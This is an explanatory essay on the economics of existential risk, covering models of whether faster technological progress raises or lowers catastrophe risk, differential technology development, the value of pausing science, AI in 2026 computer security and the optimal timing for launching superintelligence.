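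This works only if β is larger than α. Otherwise the hazard would not fall even if people gave up every gain from progress, and they could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption decline toward zero. The speed of progress would then make no difference to survival.

The planner weighs the cost of giving up another 1% of consumption against the benefit of cutting the hazard by β%. Once safety is worth buying, the best policy makes the two equal:

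*C*^(1−η) = β × *h* × *V*

*V* is the expected welfare of the whole future, discounted at the planner's rate. If η is 1.5, people who become four times as rich lose half as much welfare from a 1% cut in consumption. Their future is also worth more to them. If a year of life is worth four times annual consumption today, then when people are twice as rich it will be worth about 6.5 times their new, higher annual consumption. Richer people will therefore give up a larger share of their income for the same protection.

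While people are poor, it is best to spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later it is best to spend more and more, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who studied how inequality changes with growth. Economists use his name for several things, including pollution, that seem to get worse and then better as countries grow rich.

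Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on η. If η is above 1, there is an upper limit to how good life can get, however rich people are. *V* levels off while the cost of safety keeps shrinking, so the hazard falls exponentially. If η is below 1, the welfare cost of a 1% sacrifice rises as fast as the value of the future, and the hazard settles at a constant level. This is what happens at different values of η with the simulation's other figures unchanged:

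| η | Hazard in the long run | Long-run growth of consumption | Chance of indefinite survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 1% a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in inverse proportion to time | 1% | Zero |
| 1.25 | Halves every 312 years | 0.9% | Above zero |
| 1.5 | Halves every 173 years | 0.8% | Above zero |
| 2 | Halves every 104 years | 0.7% | Above zero |

In this model, an eventual catastrophe is therefore certain with Stern's η of 1, while humanity has a chance of avoiding one with Nordhaus's η of 2. A high η helps later generations here because rich people with a high η hardly miss the consumption they give up for safety. In the climate debate, it was a reason to do less for later generations, because they will be rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of η from macroeconomics.

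If η is below 1, faster technological progress cannot prevent an existential catastrophe and may bring one sooner. With η at 0.5, a world that stopped at the technology of 1949 could expect to last about 4,200 years, while one that kept growing would eventually have a life expectancy of about 200 years.

### A simulated time of perils

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. The hazard rises from 0.02% a year in 1949 to 0.1% today and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049, when the planner starts spending on safety. It falls back to today's level around 2150. The probability of survival from today on is about 65%.

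Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider a sudden ten-year jump in technology, which raises its level by 22%. Because humanity skips ten years of danger, cumulative risk falls by 0.011 and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard by 2.6% in every future year would have the same effect. This gain is small for such a large jump. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points within a decade.

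In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the first draft asked why the paper's graphs span hundreds of years when debates about AI usually cover the next 20 to 100. A large enough acceleration in technology would shorten the graphs' timescale to that range. If technology grew by 20% a year from now on, the world would pass through each level of technology in a tenth of the time. Cumulative risk would fall by at least nine-tenths, and the probability of survival would rise to 96% or more.

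This assumes that policy keeps up. A century from now, the planner in the simulation gives up about 60% of what people could consume, although people are still nearly three times as rich as today. With 20% growth, governments would have to go from no sacrifice to that level within about ten years.

The planner also spends nothing on safety before 2049, which is unrealistic because governments already spend something. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the first dollars spent are extremely effective, spending starts early and grows while the hazard is still rising, but the long-run results stay the same.

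Greater patience has a similar effect to greater wealth, because both make the planner care more about the future relative to a little more consumption today. With the simulation's figures, patience has the larger effect. Making technology 10% more advanced forever lowers the hazard in the distant future by about 2%, whereas cutting the planner's discount rate from 2% to 1.8% lowers it by about 8%. Wealth would have the larger effect only if η were above 3.

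In the model, lasting safety also requires technology to keep growing forever. If technology grew only as a power of time, the exponent would have to be above 5 for humanity to have any chance, so that each doubling of elapsed time multiplied technology by more than 32. Exponential growth meets this condition, but growth that stops at a ceiling does not, however high the ceiling. If technology eventually stops improving, lasting safety would have to come from something else, such as an invention that removes the danger altogether.

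### When progress itself is the danger

So far, all risk has come from the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress too:

*h* = *h̄* × *A*^α × *Ȧ*^ζ × *x*^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) describes how the danger changes when people run more experiments at once. If ζ is 1, two simultaneous experiments are exactly as dangerous as two in a row, as in Jones's Russian roulette. If ζ is above 1, they are more dangerous together, perhaps because accidents interact or inspectors cannot watch both. If ζ is below 1, they are less dangerous together.

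Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years. Without a policy response, acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

A planner who already pays for safety will respond to a higher yearly hazard by paying more. This moves the threshold from 1 to 1 + β/(η − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's figures. The table shows how a brief doubling of speed changes the risk of passing through a given range of technology:

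| ζ | Yearly hazard, no policy response | Cumulative risk, no policy response | Cumulative risk, planner responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 0.54 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 0.57 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 0.62 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 0.66 times |

A higher η lowers the threshold, to 2 if η is 3. When η is high, each further cut in consumption hurts much more than the last, so the planner reacts less to a sudden rise in danger. The lower threshold is surprising, since a high η is also what makes people buy safety as they grow richer.

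The last column of the table is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that one sacrifice protects people against every experiment under way. That assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a new pathogen whichever laboratory it came from, but wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point this out and do not present the model as a thorough study of transition risk.

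The higher threshold also applies only once the planner starts spending on safety. In the simulation, that happens around 2049, so the threshold would still be 1 for now.

### The safest speed

The 2025 revision combines the two kinds of risk. According to the passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business website, some growth rate can minimize total risk if simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones. Slower growth adds state risk, and faster growth adds transition risk. The safest rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

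To see how this works, suppose that a dangerous range of technology would take 100 years to cross at the present speed. The state risk is 0.1% a year. The transition risk is 0.025% a year at the present speed and rises with the square of the speed (ζ = 2):

| Speed of progress | Years to cross the range | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
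| Half the present speed | 200 | 0.2 | 0.013 | 19% |
| Present speed | 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 12% |
| 2 times | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 4 times | 25 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 10 times | 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 23% |

Doubling the speed is safest here, and a tenfold speedup is riskier than halving the speed. If the exponent ζ were 1, cumulative transition risk would be 0.025 at every speed, and faster would always be safer. The case for a very large acceleration therefore depends on the value of ζ, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not try to estimate.

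Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate "may easily be high", and that there is no trade-off between consumption and survival below that rate. 2PM goes further and concludes that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. This conclusion does not follow, because the safest rate can be above zero but lower than the present one. If the state risk in the example were 0.01% a year and the transition risk 0.09%, the safest speed would be a third of the present speed.

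*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how slowing AI development would change the chance of a catastrophe in a scenario where that chance is 75% at full speed. A rule limits the computing power that a laboratory uses to make its models more capable to 7.7% of its total, down from 50%, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, all from extra state risk. In ten versions of the scenario that assume safety research works, rules of this kind lower the chance by 15 to 71 points. The outcome depends far more on what researchers achieve with the extra time than on the delay itself.

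In slides for a conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed what someone would have to believe for their argument to favor faster AI development:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or at least does not rise much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will make the trade-off between consumption and safety well.

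Someone who accepts all three conditions should prefer faster AI even if survival is their only goal. But the argument does not show how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or whether they should slow down particular kinds of AI. The first condition fails if AI brings dangerous technologies forward more than protective ones.

### Governments that are not ideal planners

The third condition is the easiest to doubt. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend much less on preventing catastrophes than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Shulman and Thornley's figures to estimate β. A package costing about 0.06% of world consumption over ten years would lower the risk by at least 5%, which implies a β of at least 87 instead of 2. If protection were that cheap and the rest of the simulation were unchanged, the planner would have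 started paying for it in 1949.

Actual spending is hard to compare with this ideal. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what the world sacrifices to reduce the risk, because it leaves out both what people lose when regulations forbid risky activities and measures that also guard against smaller disasters.

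Bad policy does not by itself reverse the result. If governments buy half as much safety as they should at each level of technology, the hazard still depends only on that level, and moving faster still lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged. The result can reverse if protection improves with time instead of with technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. Slowly improving institutions would by themselves cut it to a quarter after 100 years and a ninth after 200, whatever happens to technology, but advancing technology pushes it up. If technology doubles over the first 300 years and continues on the same curve, humanity has an 82% chance of survival. If technology grows eightfold in that time and continues on the steeper curve, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

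They reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. It may be reasonable to expect institutions to catch up eventually at 2% growth a year, but much less so if a century of progress takes ten years.

In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that governments may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens are. A single planner would never do this. If rivalry between countries kept *x* close to 1 forever, the hazard would keep rising with technology, a catastrophe would be certain, and faster progress would only bring it sooner. Growing wealth helps only if countries can also agree to give up the same advantages, and the model does not include how they would reach such an agreement.

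### Does wealth protect against the right dangers?

David Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for a time of perils, but he rejected the 2020 version of it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes that version as a model in which inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology, and larger economies face a higher risk each year. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he objected that the model assumed consumption causes existential risk, whereas the most worrying dangers probably come from advancing technology. If so, a society that consumed less but kept inventing might be no safer.

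The new model answers part of this objection because the hazard now rises with technology itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that it meets the objection. But they still assume that giving up consumption can reduce the danger faster than technology increases it (β > α). This is plausible for dangers that come from using a technology, since a government can ban a risky production method and accept lower consumption. It is less plausible when knowledge alone can cause harm. If anyone with a cheap laboratory could make a deadly pathogen, everyone else's restraint would not stop a terrorist. Society would need defenses that work against people who ignore the rules, and it is uncertain whether money can buy them.

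Some evidence suggests that richer societies care more about safety in general. *The Returns to Science* finds that models in which growing societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data. But this may not carry over to extinction risks, which people can't see as they can see polluted air and dangerous factories. Cleaning up pollution and factories also mostly benefits the country that pays for it, while most of the benefit of reducing an extinction risk goes to foreigners and later generations.

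### Stopping for good

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if all risk came from developing new technologies, the safest choice would be to stop. Stopping permanently would prevent any further dangerous experiments, while slowing down would only delay them. Acceleration can therefore be safer than slow growth even when a complete stop would be safest.

Whether stopping growth is safest in practice depends on how dangerous today's technology is. Some readers of the first draft thought that most of the risk would disappear if growth stopped now, because the largest dangers, such as misaligned AI, do not exist yet. Others replied that nuclear weapons and much of the knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic already exist.

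A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the case for speeding through the danger fails if the risk peaks high enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is only 0.01% a year now, but passing through the peak would carry a 50% chance of one, after which the world would be safe. Stopping progress forever would give people better odds of avoiding catastrophe for the first 6,900 years and worse odds after that. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or who discounts the future even slightly, should prefer to stop, but someone who gives all future generations equal weight should not.

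Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Calls to slow down usually come from people worried about the distant future, so the model reverses the usual positions on this point. A temporary stop does not avoid the peak in risk, and it adds the risk of the waiting period unless people use the time to make the peak less dangerous.

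### Progress and the date of the end

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Toby Ord asks a different question, which is whether the whole future would be better if a burst of progress left everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, permanently one year ahead of schedule. He points out that the usual argument for answering yes ignores how the future ends. That argument is that life improves over time, so everyone from then on would live at a slightly higher level.

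If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, advancing progress by a year is good. People skip one year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which could be much higher. But the end could instead come at a certain stage of progress, through nuclear war, exhausted resources or the slow build-up of bureaucracy. Advancing progress by a year would then also bring the end a year earlier, so people would skip a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

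Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He argues that even a detailed historical record of progress making life better cannot settle whether more progress would be good. But if the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end has a fixed date is enough for the expected gain from faster progress to match the expected loss.

This argument is about how much welfare the future contains, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, and the two questions can have different answers. If some future invention is certain to destroy humanity, faster progress does not change the chance of survival, but it brings the catastrophe sooner, so people lose years they would otherwise have had.

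Ord mentions a third possibility, in which advancing progress brings forward the hazard of each stage rather than the date of the end. This is state risk, and it connects the two arguments. Skipping a year then gives up one year of present welfare but also removes that year's chance of losing everything that comes later. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, skipping a year is worthwhile if the future is expected to contain more than 1,000 years' worth of present welfare. It easily does in a time of perils with a good chance of long survival. If the hazard stays at 0.1% forever and life never improves, the future is worth exactly 1,000 such years, and skipping a year brings no net gain or loss.

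All of this assumes that the present is worth having. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will end that suffering, has reason to speed up progress even if this makes humanity end sooner. Ord accepts that this argument could be correct, but it is very different from the usual case for progress.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord also explains why pure time preference hides the problem. Suppose welfare grows by 1% a year for 500 years, until a technology people have developed ends it. Advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer, so the total loss is one year of present welfare. But a planner with a ρ of 2% sees a *gain* of about one year of present welfare, because everything good arrives earlier and an end five centuries away counts for almost nothing. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling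 because the benefit to people now would depend on ignoring what people at the end lose. He still thinks progress may be better than permanent stagnation, and that speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others could lengthen the future instead of only moving it forward.

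## Does it matter which research is speeded up or slowed down?

The case for moving quickly through a dangerous period assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with slowly improving institutions in which only the factors that raise the hazard speed up, and humanity's chance of survival drops to zero. People on the faster path might not realize this, because the hazard would still fall every year, though too slowly for humanity to survive.

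The same model can show what happens if people speed up safety instead. Suppose technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*k*, while better protection multiplies it by (1 + *t*)^(−*s*). If we measure *t* in centuries and the hazard starts at 1 per century (about 1% a year, ten times as high as in the earlier example), cumulative risk is 1/(*s* − *k* − 1). It is finite only if *s* is more than 1 above *k*:

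| Change | *k* | *s* | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| Only technology speeds up | 1.5 | 2 | infinite | zero |
| Only safety speeds up | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 51% |
| Technology stops, safety keeps improving | 0 | 2 | 1 | 37% |

Doubling the speed of the whole original path, including safety, also gives a 37% chance of survival. Speeding up safety alone gives a higher chance than either this or stopping technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say such selective changes may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

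### Changing the order of inventions

The idea behind differential technological development is that it matters which research is speeded up or slowed down. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. In the 2019 version that Wen (2024) quotes, Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, including those that reduce natural risks.

Bostrom also conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. A ban would then only delay a dangerous invention, but the delay could still matter. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of vaccines. People could have invented them before they began crossing oceans, and doing so could have prevented the pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

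Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's broad principle into a method for dealing with one specific risk at a time. Their definition, as Sandberg gives it, is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". When they published the paper in a journal, Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, gave the approach a new name but kept its content. It starts by sorting technologies according to their effect on the chosen risk:

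| Type | Effect on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes the harm likelier or worse | Easier ways to engineer pathogens |
| Risk-reducing: safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Risk-reducing: defensive | Protects people without changing it | Vaccines |
| Risk-reducing: substitute | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar power instead of coal |
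| Neutral | Has no noticeable effect on this risk | Better telescopes, if the risk is a pandemic |

Governments can then act through research funding and regulation, philanthropists through grants, and companies through their research policies. Sandbrink and colleagues see this as a way to generate options, which policymakers should still assess for other effects.

Money can change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, though each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is another example. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost nine-tenths. Early buyers therefore made a substitute for fossil fuels cheaper for later ones.

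### What a year without science would cost

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, an update of the 2023 study mentioned earlier, Clancy (2024) asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. Clancy worries that advances in biology will soon let small groups engineer pathogens far deadlier than natural ones. From then on, everyone would face an extra yearly chance *d* of dying. A one-year pause would delay this danger by a year, but people would lose the benefits of a year of research.

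In a simple version of the model, a parent has a child just as the dangerous era begins. An extra year of danger gives the child an additional chance *d* of dying, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. The expected loss is therefore 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits of the research arrive slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. Higher income adds about 0.125% to the grandchild's lifetime welfare, and better health adds 0.261%. Science is worth continuing if 2*d* is less than the sum of these gains, or *d* is below about 0.19% a year.

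In the full model, a year of science permanently raises incomes by 0.25%. It also accounts for 56% of the yearly gain in life expectancy, or a little over two months of life per person. On average, people wait 74 years for these benefits, whereas an engineered pandemic could spread in weeks. The wait consists of 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to spread around the world.

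Clancy applies no pure time preference but discounts future welfare by 2% a year to account for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer predict what science will do. Most of that 2% reflects the chance that transformative AI arrives.

The risk estimates come from a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions, exchanged arguments with 14 biosecurity experts. Clancy converts their answers into yearly risks and assumes that the dangerous era starts in about 15 years. In his preferred model, which has the more realistic treatment of health, the results are:

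| Source of the risk estimate | Extra yearly risk of death | Good done per dollar of science |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous era | none | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 |

A value of 1 in the last column represents the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The break-even risk is more than three times the experts' estimate and more than 60 times the superforecasters'. It is slightly higher than the share of humanity that died of Covid-19 in 2021, so stopping science would be worthwhile only if a disaster at least that large happened every year of the dangerous era.

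### How extinction changes the answer

Those figures include the people who would die but not the loss of humanity's long-term future. Clancy converts the superforecasters' forecasts into an added extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 a year, and the experts' forecasts into a risk of 1 in 4,375 a year.

In Clancy's preferred model, the net benefit of a year of science equals about 8 days of the world's present welfare on the experts' figures and 11 days on the superforecasters'. A 1-in-4,375 chance of losing a future worth 95 years of present welfare is also an expected loss of about 8 days, so on the experts' estimate a pause is better if the long-term future is worth more than 95 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' estimate, it has to be worth more than about 19,000 years. In the simpler model, where science does more for health, these thresholds rise to 472 and 91,000 years.

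The discount rate can therefore determine whether pausing science is better than continuing it. If income keeps growing by 1% a year and population stays constant, the future is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4%, and 19,000 years at 0.05%. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, it is worth about 6,000 years. A pause is then better if the experts are right, but continuing is better if the superforecasters are right.

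Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for three reasons. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also rated the risk from asteroids and other natural disasters 14 times as high as the least worried did, which suggests general pessimism. And biosecurity experts' estimates of the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022 added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, but only one seems to have happened. The last reason is weak, because one attack in a decade is little evidence about the chance of something far worse.

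Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that the necessary discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous era by producing defenses sooner. Scientists can change direction quickly in a crisis, and about 5% of new papers after May 2020 were related to Covid-19. Multiplying these chances leaves about a 6% probability that faster science raises extinction risk enough to matter.

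Clancy declines to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. But by his numbers, a 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk would outweigh the benefits of science if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. He also sees a 6% chance that faster science would *lower* a serious extinction risk. The answer depends on which effect is larger, which the model does not determine.

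Earlier AI would make a pause look better. With a 2% yearly chance of a radical change, there is a 74% chance that the present world will last the 15 years until the dangerous era and a 22% chance that it will last the 74 years until the benefits. At 5% a year, those chances drop to 46% and 2%, so the expected benefits fall much more than the expected harm.

Clancy concludes that society should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. In his model, speeding up all science is a poor way to reduce extinction risk. It lengthens the dangerous era by a year, and that era lasts 50 years on average, so the extra research would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to break even. He estimates that a typical year of science would cut it by 0.26%, though research aimed directly at the danger could reduce it much more.

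Pausing all science also gives up many benefits to delay one danger. Suppose a narrower pause would delay the dangerous era by the same year. Even without counting extinction, it would be worthwhile on the experts' figures if it gave up less than about 30% of the benefits of science. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to give up less than 2%.

### Telling dangerous research from useful research

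In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that any attempt to do so would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near. People would have to use that time to build protection.

Funders can sometimes avoid research that could both help and harm by choosing another route to the same benefit. Some scientists make pathogens more transmissible to study them, which could help with vaccines but could also cause a pandemic. Sandberg suggests funding universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens instead. This is harder when a defense depends on the dangerous technology, because slowing the technology also slows the defense. Cryptographers can already develop encryption to withstand quantum computers because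 they know what those computers will be able to break, but few threats are so well understood in advance.

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Training language models on human feedback made them better at following people's wishes and helped turn them into commercially successful products. Suppose a dangerous form of AI is 20 years away and the methods to control it are 25 years away. A project that brings the methods forward by two years and the AI by one reduces the gap from five years to four. If it brings the AI forward by three years instead, the gap grows to six. Such research helps if it speeds up the methods by more than it speeds up the AI, but researchers rarely know either number.

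Predictions about the effects of research can be badly wrong, even about the direction of the effect. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to build stealth bombers.

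Sandberg replies that some technologies' effects are much easier to predict. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Steady trends also make prediction easier. For example, as reading DNA gets cheaper, people can predict that it will become nearly impossible to keep their genomes private. Prediction is least reliable for general-purpose technologies such as AI, whose effects are indirect and mixed. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer.

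### Rivals who do not comply

Slowing a technology requires nearly everyone's cooperation. Suppose ten laboratories are each considering a harmful experiment, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. With 50 laboratories, it is over 99%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse.

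The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If ten funders each have a 90% chance of wrongly rejecting a good vaccine project, there is still a 65% chance that at least one pays for it. A country can also stockpile vaccines without its rivals' permission, which is why Sandberg puts more hope in speeding up protective research than in slowing dangerous research.

Bans have worked best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. In 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons still seems low. But the US failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the code. Sandberg finds no ban that was completely effective, but a partly effective ban can still be useful if the aim is to gain time. Open research is also easier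 to restrict than the use of a technology, because scientists, unlike criminals, depend on legal funding.

Slowing down can backfire between rival states. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that slowed down on its own could therefore let its rival catch up and become less cautious. The leader would do better to slow only the risky uses and keep working on safety, if it can separate the two.

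### Computer security in 2026

AI is now changing both attack and defense in computer security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which its AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Programmers usually look for such bugs by running software on huge numbers of test inputs, but this can miss the one input that causes a crash. A proof covers every input within its stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years, so they were practical for few projects.

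The proofs are still narrow in scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one type of chip and operating system. They rule out crashes and memory errors under those conditions, but they cannot prevent an employee from giving away a password.

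Attackers have meanwhile become faster. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers repurposed a protective technology, software that security teams had built to test their own defenses. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. More proofs like those Anthropic published would therefore do little about many of these attacks, which succeed because organizations neglect basic precautions.

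AI has also made repairs faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But a repair protects people only once they install it. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days to exploit a flaw, while developers needed 30 days to write a repair and users took another 30 to install it, just in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the developers' to one, but users still take 30 days, everyone is exposed for 29 days, even though AI sped up the developers' work as much as the attackers'.

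These attacks are far from an existential catastrophe, but they show why favoring defensive research may not be enough. The same general-purpose models help both sides, so the outcome depends largely on who can use them first and how quickly defenders act. In the example, defenders would need a 29-day head start. A developer could provide that by giving its newest model to software maintainers before releasing it publicly, but many of the attackers the NCSC describes use cheap open models or illegally resold access, which the developer does not control.

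## When would it pay to delay advanced AI?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly. He estimated that if people could eventually live around the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies, we would lose about 100 trillion potential lives for each second of delay. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a ten-million-year delay would use up only 1% of a billion-year future. Lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay at least that long.

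But at a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly die out long before a ten-million-year wait was over. For someone who cares about the whole future, the main drawback of delaying AI is therefore the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, perhaps something that well-designed AI could have prevented.

### When another year stops helping

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a simple rule for when to delay, taken from a 2021 model by Damon Binder. In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligent AI at any time. A safe launch ends all other dangers, and an unsafe one kills everyone. Waiting makes a safe launch more likely but exposes humanity to the other dangers for longer. Under the rule, humanity should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a larger percentage than the annual risk from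 those dangers.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth every year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5%, while a background hazard of 0.1% takes away very little. The yearly gain then shrinks until it equals the hazard, which happens when

risk at launch = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

Here *h* is the background hazard and *r* is the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls, about 0.105 for a tenth a year. The best launch date depends heavily on *h*:

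| Background hazard | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% a year | 8.7% | 8 years |

With a hazard of 0.1%, waiting 29 years raises humanity's overall chance of success from 80% to 96%. A breakthrough today that halved the launch risk would shorten the wait by about six and a half years but leave the risk at launch the same, because the rule is to launch once the remaining risk is low enough.

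People who care mainly about their own survival, or that of their government, face a higher background hazard than humanity does, so they will launch advanced AI sooner. By this rule, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction should accept nine times as much risk as is best for humanity.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison with different numbers. It assumes that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research reduces that chance by one percentage point. Natural dangers add about 0.0001 points a year, and nuclear war about 0.001. The paper concludes that the best argument for developing AI quickly is the danger from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. On Toby Ord's figures, all dangers besides AI add up to about 7% per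 century, or 0.07 points a year, so even that argument is weak. Developing AI quickly would be safer only if the other dangers were about to become much worse, or if safety research were achieving much less than the paper assumes.

### Launching for the sake of people alive today

The answer changes if only people who already exist count, as on the person-affecting view. Most of them will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, where a player who declines is safe.

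His first calculation is a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

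(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom considers the estimate conservative because it leaves out better lives, fewer accidents and the possibility of copying minds onto computers.

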